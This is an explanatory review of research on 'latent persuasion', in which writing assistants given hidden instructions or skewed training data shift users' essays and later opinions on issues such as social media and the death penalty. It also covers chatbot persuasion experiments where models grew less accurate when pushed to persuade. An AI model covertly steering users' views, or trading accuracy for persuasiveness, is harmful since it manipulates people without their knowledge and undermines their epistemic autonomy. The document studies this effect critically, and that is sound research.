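# Latent persuasion: how opinionated AI writing assistants shift what users write and think

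## What latent persuasion is and why it bears on epistemic autonomy

Latent persuasion occurs when a language model shifts people's opinions by suggesting some views more often than others as they write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term after an experiment in which a slanted writing assistant shifted both what participants wrote about social media and the attitude they reported afterwards. A writing assistant is software that proposes, completes or rewrites text. The simplest kind is the predictive text on a phone, which 44% of Americans use at least somewhat often, according to a survey cited in *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026). Most people regard such software as a way to type faster. If it also shifts their views, it is unclear how far those views are still their own.

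### How a suggestion comes to lean one way

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it has a phrase or a paragraph. Developers set a parameter called temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely words, so the same opening can lead to different continuations.

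An inline suggestion is a continuation of this kind that appears at the cursor. In the interface Jakesch and colleagues built, a 750-millisecond pause in typing triggered a request to the model. About a second and a half after the writer paused, grey text began to appear letter by letter, as though somebody were typing along. The writer could press tab to accept the suggestion one word at a time, press another key to get a different suggestion, or ignore it and keep typing.

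An opinionated model produces text that favors one side of a question more often than others. Any single suggestion may be true and sensible, and the slant shows only across many suggestions, most of which a given user never sees.

Training data can give an assistant a slant that nobody chose. In 2018 Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, examined public review collections that a developer might use to build an assistant for reviewers. Average ratings were 3.59 stars out of five on Yelp, 3.93 on TripAdvisor and 4.16 on Amazon. The researchers tried to remove the skew by training a system on equal numbers of Yelp reviews at each star level, but its suggestions still leaned positive. At the beginnings of sentences, paid raters judged the system's phrase more positive than what the original reviewer had written at the same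 spot in 164 of 263 cases. The researchers were not certain why. The negative reviews were longer than the positive ones, so review length doesn't explain it. Perhaps even one-star reviews contain positive phrases, such as a mention of the friend who recommended the place.

Instructing a model is a faster way to make its suggestions favor one side. Jakesch and colleagues added a line before the user's text asking OpenAI's GPT-3 to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. When a writer argued firmly for the other side, the model's continuations followed the writer, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to steer the model back to the intended view. Users saw neither instruction. A company that runs an assistant could do the same, or could choose training texts that suit its purpose, and the researchers expect that some operators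 may want to sell this kind of influence.

### Persuasion that may have no persuader

In ordinary persuasion, someone composes and delivers a message to get an audience to believe something. A nudge instead works through the setting in which people make a choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who coined the term, define it as any feature of that setting that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or much altering economic incentives. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) recall Thaler and Sunstein's example of a cafeteria, where people tend to reach for whatever is closest.

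Jakesch and colleagues present latent persuasion as an extension of the nudge from behaviour to opinion. An opinionated model makes some views easier to express than others, which the writer must type out in full. The words end up in the user's own text, and the user has chosen each of them, if only by pressing a key. A model "may be opinionated by accident", with a slant that varies by user, product and context, and even its developer may not know about the slant. In one small example, the makers of the Yelp system took steps to balance it and learned only from a separate test with human raters that they had failed.

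The contrast with nudges is less clear than it looks. Jakesch and colleagues write that choice architectures are visible, whereas the preferences built into a model may be opaque. But a diner who sees the salad at the front can't see why it was put there, just as a writer sees each suggestion but not why the model selected it. The writer is worse off mainly because the diner can look at the other dishes, while the writer rarely sees the phrases the model is unlikely to suggest.

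### Slanted suggestions in reviews, 2018 to 2022

The first experiments were about restaurants and films. Arnold and colleagues asked 38 people to write four reviews each on a phone, two of good experiences and two of poor ones. At each point the software generated 400 candidate phrases and moved either the more positive or the more negative ones to the front, provided they were plausible in context. The researchers called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants would think about speed and not take them as advice on what to say.

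Annotators then scored every sentence from 0 to 2 for positive content. Reviews written with positive-leaning suggestions averaged 1.22, against 0.98 with negative-leaning ones. This gap was about three quarters of the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating. Negative content did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the manipulation was weak, since even the "negative" suggestions were slightly positive on average. There was also no comparison group without suggestions. When participants rated the restaurants again after writing, their ratings had risen by 0.27 stars with positive-leaning suggestions and 0.1 with negative-leaning ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This was the first attempt to test whether slanted suggestions change writers' opinions as well as their text, and with 38 participants it could easily have missed a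 small effect.

*How do people interact with biased text prediction models while writing?* (Bhat, Agashe and Joshi, 2021) reports a pilot in which six people wrote film reviews with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-2, tuned on positive reviews, negative reviews or both. Most of the six sensed the slant, and users often denied that it had influenced them. Outside readers who guessed each writer's rating from the review alone were always within 0.7 points, and their errors had no consistent direction. The pilot therefore provides no evidence of a shift in sentiment, though six reviews are too few to settle the question.

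In a more informative follow-up, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) had 14 amateur writers think aloud as they reviewed films. The writers received suggestions from a model tuned on reviews that averaged either 2.5 or 8.5 out of 10. The researchers measured misalignment as the writer's rating of the film minus that average, so a writer who gave a film 9 and received suggestions from the 2.5 model had a misalignment of 6.5.

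Writers whose view matched the model's generally did not notice any slant. One said it felt like a conversation in which both parties were "hating on the movie together". Some writers whose ratings were a few points from the model's drifted towards its view. One, who had rated the film 5, began with a mildly favourable review, turned negative midway after a run of negative suggestions, and told the researchers "I was convinced". Another writer in a similar position resisted, softening "the movie is just boring" to "the movie did get boring to watch". Writers who flatly disagreed with the model mostly rejected its suggestions or reversed them, and one was so irritated by its praise that the review came out harsher than planned. The categories are loose, since the published score ranges for "aligned" and "slightly misaligned" overlap, and the sample is tiny. The pattern is still plausible,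 and it is awkward because the people whom the suggestions moved were not those best placed to spot the slant.

All of these writers were judging a meal or a film they had experienced. Until 2023, no one had tested whether the same thing would happen to opinions on public issues, where people have less first-hand knowledge and more is at stake.

### The dispute over epistemic autonomy

Arnold and colleagues closed by asking "what autonomy are we ceding in exchange for efficiency". The kind relevant to latent persuasion is epistemic autonomy, a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs by assessing reasons for themselves.

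Susser and colleagues give the fullest argument that hidden influence damages autonomy. They write about decisions in general but include influence on beliefs. They say autonomy requires competency, the ability to deliberate and act on the outcome, and authenticity, the ability to endorse one's values and aims on reflection as one's own. A persuader offers reasons or incentives that the other person can weigh, while a coercer removes every acceptable alternative but does so with the victim's knowledge. A manipulator acts covertly, so the target cannot weigh the influence.

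Susser and colleagues illustrate this with two stories. In the first, friends show off fine martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink, and the person gives in. In the second, friends who know that the person worries about gaining weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is sure to see them, and the person decides to stay sober. Susser and colleagues count only the second as manipulation, even though it left the person better off by the person's own standards, because the person in the first story knew about the pressure and could take it into account.

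An opinionated model resembles the articles in that users can see its content but not how that content was selected. But Susser and colleagues add that an influence is manipulative only if it is hidden intentionally. They argue that everyone expects to be unaware of some causes of their experience, so influences hidden by accident would probably not undermine a person's sense of authorship. On this view, an operator who secretly instructs the model engages in a manipulative practice, but a developer whose model is cheerful because it was trained on Yelp reviews does not.

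That rule is sensible for assigning blame but less convincing as an account of what happens to the writer, whose text, later attitude and ignorance could be the same in both cases. Their own definition also covers influence that works by "undermining usually reliable assumptions", and users make assumptions about writing assistants. Two of the writers in the 2022 study by Bhat and colleagues believed that the suggestions reflected what people on the internet thought of the film. The researchers had selected the training reviews by rating, but the belief would have been just as wrong if the skew had been accidental. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a study of AI answers to questions, likewise locates the threat to autonomy in effects that nobody need intend. It reports that how detailed an answer is and how confidently it is worded can change both which side people take and how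 strongly they take it.

One objection is that people form very few of their beliefs by weighing the reasons themselves. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and argues that these beliefs can be rational. Suppose A has evidence for a proposition and B has none. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it, B is justified in believing it too, even if B could never follow A's evidence. Hardwig calls complete intellectual independence a "romantic ideal" and argues that anyone who pursued it across the board would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Asking a second expert to check the first does not restore independence, because it only adds another expert to rely on.

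Hardwig's defense of deferring to experts, as a patient does in accepting a diagnosis, does not easily extend to a writer who picks up a thought from a suggestion. The chain of deference has to end with somebody who has the evidence, and the person deferring needs grounds for thinking that it does. An inline suggestion names nobody and carries no sign that anyone has looked into the matter, and the writer may not even think of accepting it as deferring to anyone. Hardwig also restricts the argument to propositions for which there is evidence. Whether social media is good for society is partly a question of value, on which it is hard to say who the experts would be.

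*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that language models have no internal machinery for forming, holding or revising beliefs. It calls it "Epistemia" when plausible wording replaces evaluation. The claim about models is sweeping, but the objection to the patient comparison does not depend on it. Even if a model drew on excellent evidence, the phrase at the cursor would still give the writer no reason to rely on it.

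Other recent work looks for a standard between total independence and blanket deference. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat autonomy as a cluster of features that come in degrees, such as figuring things out oneself and trusting others with good reason. This seems the most usable account for latent persuasion, since it allows that an assistant can partly reduce a person's autonomy. A conference paper, *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026), separates the question of what makes a belief genuinely one's own from the more familiar ones about testimony and trust. This distinction matters here because users may never think of the assistant as telling them anything.

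The problem also has a collective side. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) analyses the threat from human interaction with language models in terms of justification that is spread across groups of people. Jakesch and colleagues note that millions of people may write with the same model and that others then read what they write. In Hardwig's terms, B would hear from many As who seemed separate but had all relied on one source, and B would have no way to tell.

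### Four questions for the evidence

Whether latent persuasion undermines epistemic autonomy therefore depends partly on facts that can be studied, such as whether users notice the influence. The film pilot suggests that people can notice a slant in the suggestions while denying that it affected them. Researchers who ask only whether the suggestions seemed balanced will not find out whether users noticed the effect on themselves.

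Whether this influence threatens a writer's autonomy depends partly on whether it works through reasons. If a suggestion reminds a writer of a consideration they had overlooked, and they change their mind because of it, that looks like ordinary persuasion through an unusual channel. It would be more troubling if their view changed because a phrase was convenient to use. But even influence through good reasons can be a problem, because someone who weighs every argument fairly can still reach a one-sided conclusion if all the arguments they see come from one side.

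Some users can resist latent persuasion, as the disagreeing film reviewers did. Baumler and Daumé had 414 people write short stories with or without single-word suggestions. In some scenarios, writers overrode suggestions that went against gender stereotypes much more often than suggestions that fitted them. Stereotypical stories outnumbered the others even when every suggestion went against the stereotype. This kind of resistance follows the writer's existing leanings, so it may protect people with settled views, good or bad, but do little for people who are undecided.

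The last question is whether the user would endorse the influence once told about it. This puts the authenticity condition into practice, and it is the hardest of the four to test because liking a tool doesn't show that a user endorses its influence. In the restaurant study, participants commented more favourably on the positive-leaning suggestions, which had made their reviews more positive. A proper test would tell people how the assistant had leaned, then ask them about both the opinion and the way they had come to hold it. The answers could differ, since the person who read the calorie articles might be glad to have stayed sober and still resent what the friends did.

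## Experiments with deliberately biased writing assistants

Jakesch and colleagues tested whether slanted suggestions shift opinions on public issues. They needed a topic on which people disagree but might still change their minds, so they chose "Is social media good for society?" from ProCon.org, a website of arguments on controversial questions. They recruited 1,506 adults in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, and showed them a mock Reddit discussion. Each participant had to write a reply of at least five sentences.

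The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. A control group of 507 people wrote without help, 508 wrote with a GPT-3 assistant that had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and 491 wrote with an assistant instructed to argue the opposite. Participants spent an average of 5.9 minutes on the task and received $1.50.

### Effects on the text

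The researchers split the posts into 9,223 sentences and paid 500 other people to judge whether each one argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When more than one judge labelled a sentence, their labels agreed 84% of the time. The judges also labelled a sample of the model's suggestions so the researchers could check whether the hidden instructions had worked. Of the full sentences the model suggested, 86% took the intended side and 8% were balanced. When the model only completed a sentence that the participant had begun, 62% took the intended side, presumably because the participant had often already set the sentence's direction.

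The control group leaned slightly against social media, arguing that it is bad in 38% of sentences and good in 28%. Participants with the favorable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures are probably odds ratios, because they come from a logistic regression, which models the odds of an outcome. If so, the share of favorable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, which is less than double.

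The researchers also scored each sentence as 1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for anything else. Each assistant shifted the average score by about 0.29 in the direction of its bias. The effect size (d), which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.5. Control posts tended to open with praise and end with criticism. The assisted posts followed the same pattern but were more positive or more negative from the first sentence on.

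Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and about 25% jointly with the model, and accepted only 11.5% whole, even though being paid gave them a reason to hurry and accept whatever appeared. About one person in four accepted none of the model's text, while one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the post. Posts finished in under 160 seconds shifted the most, by 0.38, but posts that took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.20 (d = 0.34).

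Haste therefore seems to explain only part of the effect. But comparing writers by how long they took is imperfect because accepting suggestions saves time. The slower writers probably include more people who made little use of the assistant, which would make the shift among them smaller no matter how carefully they thought.

### Effects on the attitude

After the writing task, participants answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group, 35% said it was good and 33% said it was not. Among those who used the favorable assistant, 45% said it was good, a difference of d = 0.22. The critical assistant shifted answers in the opposite direction by d = 0.19.

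With d = 0.22, a randomly chosen person who used the favorable assistant would have a more favorable attitude than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. This assumes that attitudes in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. The difference between the two people then has a standard deviation √2 times that of either group, so the probability that the assisted person is more favorable is Φ(0.22/√2) ≈ 0.56, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same calculation for the text, with d = 0.5, gives 64%.

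The influence on any one person is weak, but after a few minutes with a writing tool, ten more people in every hundred said social media was good for society.

### What participants noticed

Few participants recognized the slant. Only 10% of those who shared the model's view disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those who held the opposite view, 30% disagreed and more than half agreed. Even when the assistant contradicted participants' views, only 15% said it lacked expertise.

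Participants also had little awareness of the model's effect on them. About 34% of those who agreed with the model said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed with it.

Because of the first question's wording, the survey may overstate how many participants missed the slant. A suggestion can be reasonable and still one-sided, so a participant who noticed the slant but found each sentence sensible had no good answer to give.

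Low awareness makes it less likely that participants guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. To reduce this risk, the researchers did not put the main attitude question directly after the writing task. When asked what the study was about, most participants said it concerned opinions of social media or the use of writing assistants, and only about 14% mentioned an effect of the assistant on opinions. A demand effect is therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift. Recalculating the shift without those 14% would be a stronger check.

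### Weak points in the 2023 design

Merely having an assistant cannot explain the shifts, because the two assisted groups moved in opposite directions. No group used a neutral assistant, but the effect of having one can be estimated. Suppose that having any assistant shifts attitudes by *n*, and that a slant shifts them by a further *b* towards its own side. Then *n* + *b* = 0.22 and *n* − *b* = −0.19, which makes *b* about 0.2 and *n* close to zero. These estimates assume that both slants were equally strong, but the conclusion drawn from the opposite shifts does not depend on that assumption.

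A neutral group would still have been useful for comparing writing with an unsteered assistant to writing alone. The nearest comparison is an experiment on conversations. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) paired 1,574 people who disagreed about gun regulation. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one partner more polite or more understanding versions of a message they had just written, without changing its position. Participants accepted two thirds of the 2,742 rephrasings, but the study found no evidence that attitudes to gun regulation changed more than in unassisted conversations. This suggests that people can use a model's words without changing their minds. The comparison is loose, because these participants had already written down their own view before the model rephrased it, and views on guns may be harder to change.

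A more serious gap is that Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the writing task, because they feared that stating a view would make people feel committed to it. Instead, they asked participants afterward what they had believed beforehand. These recollections differed between treatments by 14% of a standard deviation, which the researchers interpret as a further effect of the assistant. Without an earlier measurement, however, a small chance difference between the groups at the start could explain part of the shift. All comparisons between people who agreed with the model and people who disagreed, including the awareness figures, are also less reliable because they depend on the same recollections.

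The experiment covered one topic, one model and one short session. The researchers expected the change in opinion to be temporary, and Argyle and colleagues found some support for this. Their assistant had made people more willing to respect political opponents, but when they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the effect had lasted. However, people use real assistants every day, and nobody knows whether small shifts in opinion add up.

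Jakesch and colleagues also deliberately chose a much stronger bias than most users are likely to encounter, to learn what such a system could do. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people engage with ideas while writing with an opinionated assistant, cautions that its findings on persuasion may not extend to more neutral predictive text. The length of the suggestions may also matter. Baumler and Daumé, who studied single-word suggestions, point to earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed.

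### The 2026 follow-up

Two further experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, address several of these weaknesses. The fullest press account is Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), written for the psychology news site PsyPost.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor standardized testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without an assistant. Everyone then completed a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to disguise the purpose of the study.

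According to Dolan, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side than the control group on a five-point scale. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. This suggests that the arguments alone do not explain the shift, provided that the people given the list read it with some care and saw as many arguments as the people with the assistant. Unlike the 2023 study, this experiment used a slant in only one direction, so it cannot compare opposite shifts. Still, it seems unlikely that merely having an assistant would make people more favorable to standardized tests.

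The later shift of half a point does not establish that the effect more than doubled from the d = 0.22 of 2023. Half a point is a raw difference, while d is a difference divided by the standard deviation, which the press reports do not give. If the standard deviation was 1 point, d would be 0.5, and if it was 1.5 points, d would be 0.33. On a scale from 1 to 5 the standard deviation can hardly exceed 2, and at 2 d would be 0.25. The later effect may well be larger, but the topics, models and survey questions also differed.

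The second experiment had 1,097 participants, and this time the researchers measured attitudes weeks before the writing task. This removed the reliance on memory and made it less likely that people were sticking to an answer they had just given. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the model continued that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

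Dolan reports that participants who used the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the model's, while the control group did not. This is better evidence than the 2023 survey could provide, and it extends the finding to the death penalty, on which many participants presumably already had firm views.

Participants again showed little awareness of the assistant's influence. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

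### People who accepted no suggestions

According to press coverage, attitudes shifted even among people who never accepted a suggestion (roughly 30% of those with the assistant in the first experiment). If so, users cannot avoid the influence by not accepting the assistant's suggestions.

This result is weaker than the main one. Random assignment makes the whole assisted group comparable to the whole control group, but the people who accepted no suggestions selected themselves. They may have had stronger opinions, typed too steadily for many suggestions to appear, or disliked AI. The control group contains similar people, but nobody can identify them because they had no suggestions to refuse. If people who already favored standardized testing had plenty to say and needed no help, they would accept nothing and score above the control average without any influence from the model.

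The selection could also work the other way. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, participants who accepted no suggestions started out further from the model's side than average, and a simple comparison would understate how far they moved. The second experiment allows each person's attitude to be compared with their own from weeks earlier. That would largely correct for different starting points, though people who refuse suggestions might still differ in how easily they change their minds.

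### Why the warnings failed

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Dolan that the team had expected the warnings to work because similar measures have had some success against misinformation.

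Press accounts differ on the wording of the warning. Science News likens it to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, whereas both researchers describe telling people that the suggestions were biased. Even a warning about bias gives a writer little help unless it identifies the side the model favors. If the researchers divided the 1,097 participants evenly into four groups (no assistant, unannounced bias, warning and debrief), each group had about 270 people. A study of that size can show whether a warning cancels a shift of half a point, but it could easily miss a reduction of a tenth of a point.

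The failure casts some doubt on the idea that disclosure protects autonomy. Susser and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence can take it into account, but these participants apparently knew and shifted anyway. Some may have considered the suggestions, found them convincing and kept their new view on purpose. Others may have wanted to discount the influence but been unable to tell how much of their opinion came from it. Both groups would score the same on an attitude scale, so the debrief does not show whether people endorsed how they had come to their view.

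Warnings may still change how people use an assistant. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on a writing assistant's suggestions when told it had particular values. The study measured reliance rather than attitudes, so it does not contradict the evidence that warnings failed to prevent attitude shifts. If reading a suggestion is enough to shift someone's view, a warning could lead people to accept fewer suggestions without making their opinions any less likely to change. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared alongside each suggestion.

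### Evidence from other researchers

Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman co-wrote both the 2023 and the 2026 study. No independent team appears to have published an attempt, successful or not, to replicate the attitude shift from biased inline suggestions. Any unnoticed quirk in the shared team's software, recruitment or survey questions could therefore affect both studies.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of the effect on text, and it included a neutral assistant, which the 2023 study lacked. In the experiment, 123 students in Bangladesh wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate. The biographies were identical except for the graduate's name and pronouns. Students wrote alone, with a neutral chatbot, or with one that had hidden instructions to steer men and women towards stereotypical careers. A classifier measured the share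 of "agentic" sentences in each essay, those describing independence, ambition or achievement.

| Condition | Agentic share, male graduate | Agentic share, female graduate | Essays recommending a stereotypical career |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 68% | 64% | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 72% | 48% | 71% |

The biased assistant made the essays about women markedly less agentic and left those about men roughly unchanged. None of the 42 students who used it reported noticing anything unusual in its suggestions. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a neutral assistant might reduce stereotyping compared with students writing alone, but the difference between 39% and 45% could easily be due to chance in groups of about 40.

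They also discuss an earlier study of German peer reviews by Wambsganss and colleagues (2023), which found no significant gender bias in students' writing. The assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias either, so the students had little to pick up. The Bangladeshi students had to send the chatbot at least three prompts, whereas inline suggestions appear unprompted. Because Hossain and colleagues measured only the essays, the experiment doesn't show whether the students' own beliefs about men, women and careers changed.

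## How the influence works: interviews, keystroke logs and comparison with open persuasion

The attitude experiments show that slanted suggestions can shift opinions, but not why. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had not designed the 2026 experiments to isolate a psychological mechanism. The mechanism matters because it affects which remedies are likely to work, and because epistemic autonomy depends partly on whether the influence works through reasons.

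### Five candidate explanations

The simplest explanation for the influence is that the assistant mentions a benefit or harm the writer had not considered. Another is that the writer defers to the assistant because it seems expert. In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 84% of participants who agreed with the model considered it knowledgeable.

The other explanations start from what the writer does. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), a simulation study, summarizes two classic theories of this kind. In Bem's self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behavior, so someone who rereads three favorable sentences in their own post may conclude that they like social media. In Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when what they wrote conflicts with what they believe, and they relieve it by adjusting the belief.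 Williams-Ceci also mentions biased scanning, in which one side's arguments come to mind more easily after the writing task and so weigh more when participants give their opinion in the survey.

The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Who should shift most | Would reading suggestions be enough, without writing anything slanted? |
|---|---|---|
| New information | People who had not met the arguments | Yes |
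| Deference | People who think the assistant is an expert | Yes |
| Self-perception | People with weak views who wrote slanted text | No |
| Cognitive dissonance | People who wrote against their own view | No |
| Biased scanning | People who kept thinking about one side | Yes, but the shift should fade as other arguments return to mind |

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that information explains the whole effect. If arguments had gradually convinced people, their posts should have drifted towards the model's side, but the posts leaned that way from the first sentence. However, they measured attitudes only once, at the end, so they can't rule out that suggestions slanted the first sentence immediately while writers' opinions changed more slowly. The 2026 comparison with a static list of arguments is better evidence that information isn't the whole explanation.

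Jakesch and colleagues also note that the model strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions, which fits the self-perception explanation. But people accepted more suggestions when they already agreed with the model, so the pattern could partly reflect their existing views. Deference should weaken when people learn that the source is biased, so the warnings' failure to reduce the model's influence is some evidence against that explanation.

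Telling the behavioral theories apart is harder. In the simulation study, artificial actors followed Festinger's theory, Bem's theory or a third theory based on threats to self-image. All three kinds reproduced the expected results of three classic experiments. An attitude shift after writing therefore fits several theories, and separating them would require measuring something else, such as discomfort or which arguments people can recall.

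### What writers said when they watched their own sessions

*Reactive Writers* examines the writing process. Three of its four authors, Bhat, Naaman and Jakesch, also worked on the 2023 experiment. The researchers asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write about social media with an assistant that was either favorable to it or critical of it. Right after writing, each participant watched a replay of the session, which an interviewer paused at key moments to ask what they had been thinking or planning to write.

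The researchers call this pattern reactive writing, in which people judged and elaborated on suggestions instead of first generating their own ideas. One participant, P7, went through all three steps in this pattern.

The first is attention capture. Participant P7 had planned to write about how social media helps people with particular interests, such as philosophical debates or hobbies, find each other. As P7 started typing, the assistant produced text along similar lines, and P7 switched to reading it. Another participant described the same switch: "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading."

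In agreement-governed inclusion, the writer keeps a suggestion if it seems acceptable. P7 accepted sentences that "weren't things that I would have written myself" because they did not contradict the argument P7 had in mind. Suggestions can easily meet this standard, since any one person's view is compatible with many statements about social media.

In the last step, post-hoc personalization, the writer adapts the text. P7 deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure the positives outweighed the negatives. P7 also found the accepted sentences generic and added personal experience, explaining, "I wanted to elaborate on 'why' I said it." By then P7 was defending the model's sentence as their own. P7 still denied having been influenced, pointing out that they had rejected some suggestions.

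The model's suggestions broadly matched P7's views, but P15 had planned to write mostly about the positives of social media. P15 received suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment, and accepted them because "they weren't wrong". P15 could defend each choice, but the post ended up on the opposite side from the one P15 had planned. Suggestions could also influence participants who rejected them. Two participants who disagreed with the suggestions wrote counterarguments, which kept them on the assistant's topics.

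The interviews give some support to several of the explanations. One participant said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind without the assistant, which is consistent with the assistant influencing people by giving them new information. Another thought the suggestions seemed to be written by someone who had researched the subject, and began accepting them without reading to the end, which looks like deference. But people can describe what they noticed more reliably than they can explain why their opinions changed, and few participants thought theirs had.

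*It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), an interview study of people writing with an artificial agent, provides some independent support. One participant said that reading suggestions while writing "helped me form an idea of what else to say". Others expected live suggestions to affect their arguments even if they tried to prevent it.

### What the keystroke logs add

*Reactive Writers* also analyzes keystroke logs from the 2023 experiment. After removing incomplete records and outliers, the researchers had 1,291 of the original 1,506 sessions left. Because the sample is not new, the analysis cannot serve as a replication of the earlier results.

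Participants with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but saved only about 7.5% of their time, averaging around 250 seconds compared with 269 in the control group. Suggestions were on their screens for 109 to 112 seconds. To estimate how much of this was ordinary pausing, the researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared in the control group, which gave a total of 72 seconds. The difference of roughly 40 seconds is consistent with attention capture, as people seem to have used much of the time they saved on typing to read and judge suggestions. However, the logs record only that a person stopped typing, and that person may have been reading, thinking or distracted.

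The researchers then used a language model to sort the text into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the finished posts written with its help. Text on this topic that participants typed themselves came to 7.5%, so only about half of what the posts said about it came from accepted suggestions.

Across all topics, each additional suggestion a person saw was associated with 4.4 more words on that topic in their post, about two of which they had typed themselves. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of typing something about it by 1.65. If 20% of people would otherwise have typed about a topic, seeing a suggestion would raise that share to about 29%.

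This pattern fits the interviews and could help explain why attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Someone who rejects a suggested sentence about loneliness may still write about loneliness. Their post would then lean towards the model's side in their own words, and self-perception or dissonance could shift their attitude to match.

The researchers say that their work is "not strictly causal". The model continues whatever the writer has begun, so someone who starts typing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction, and some of the correlation must reflect the writer's influence on the model. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are stronger causal evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and people with the favorable one wrote more about global connections.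 Comparing only the words people typed themselves would better test whether the assistant influenced their writing beyond the text they accepted.

*Reactive Writers* suggests that when writers elaborate on a new topic, their opinions may change too, because people tend to find arguments more convincing when they have developed them themselves. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt this. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, they found that political messages designed to make people elaborate through interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The result does not rule the idea out, because responding to a chatbot is different from writing a post under one's own name.

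### Chatbots that argue openly

When a chatbot argues for a position, the user can see this and argue back. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on this kind of persuasion with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, the persuasive conditions shifted agreement by 9.4 points relative to a control group. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

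Providing information was the most persuasive technique the researchers found. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The emphasis on facts also made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.

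*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against people, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers then limited a model to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage disappeared against debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit changed message length and speed as well as the number of claims, so the test does not isolate the effect of information. A long list of claims might also persuade people because it looks like a strong case, which would be closer to deference than to learning.

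Inline suggestions are far shorter than chatbot replies. They ran to about 24 words in the 2026 autocomplete study, while the models in the 2026 chatbot experiments averaged 294 words per reply. A writer who saw ten suggestions would have read less text than in one average chatbot reply. Latent persuasion therefore seems unlikely to rely on the volume of text as chatbot persuasion does.

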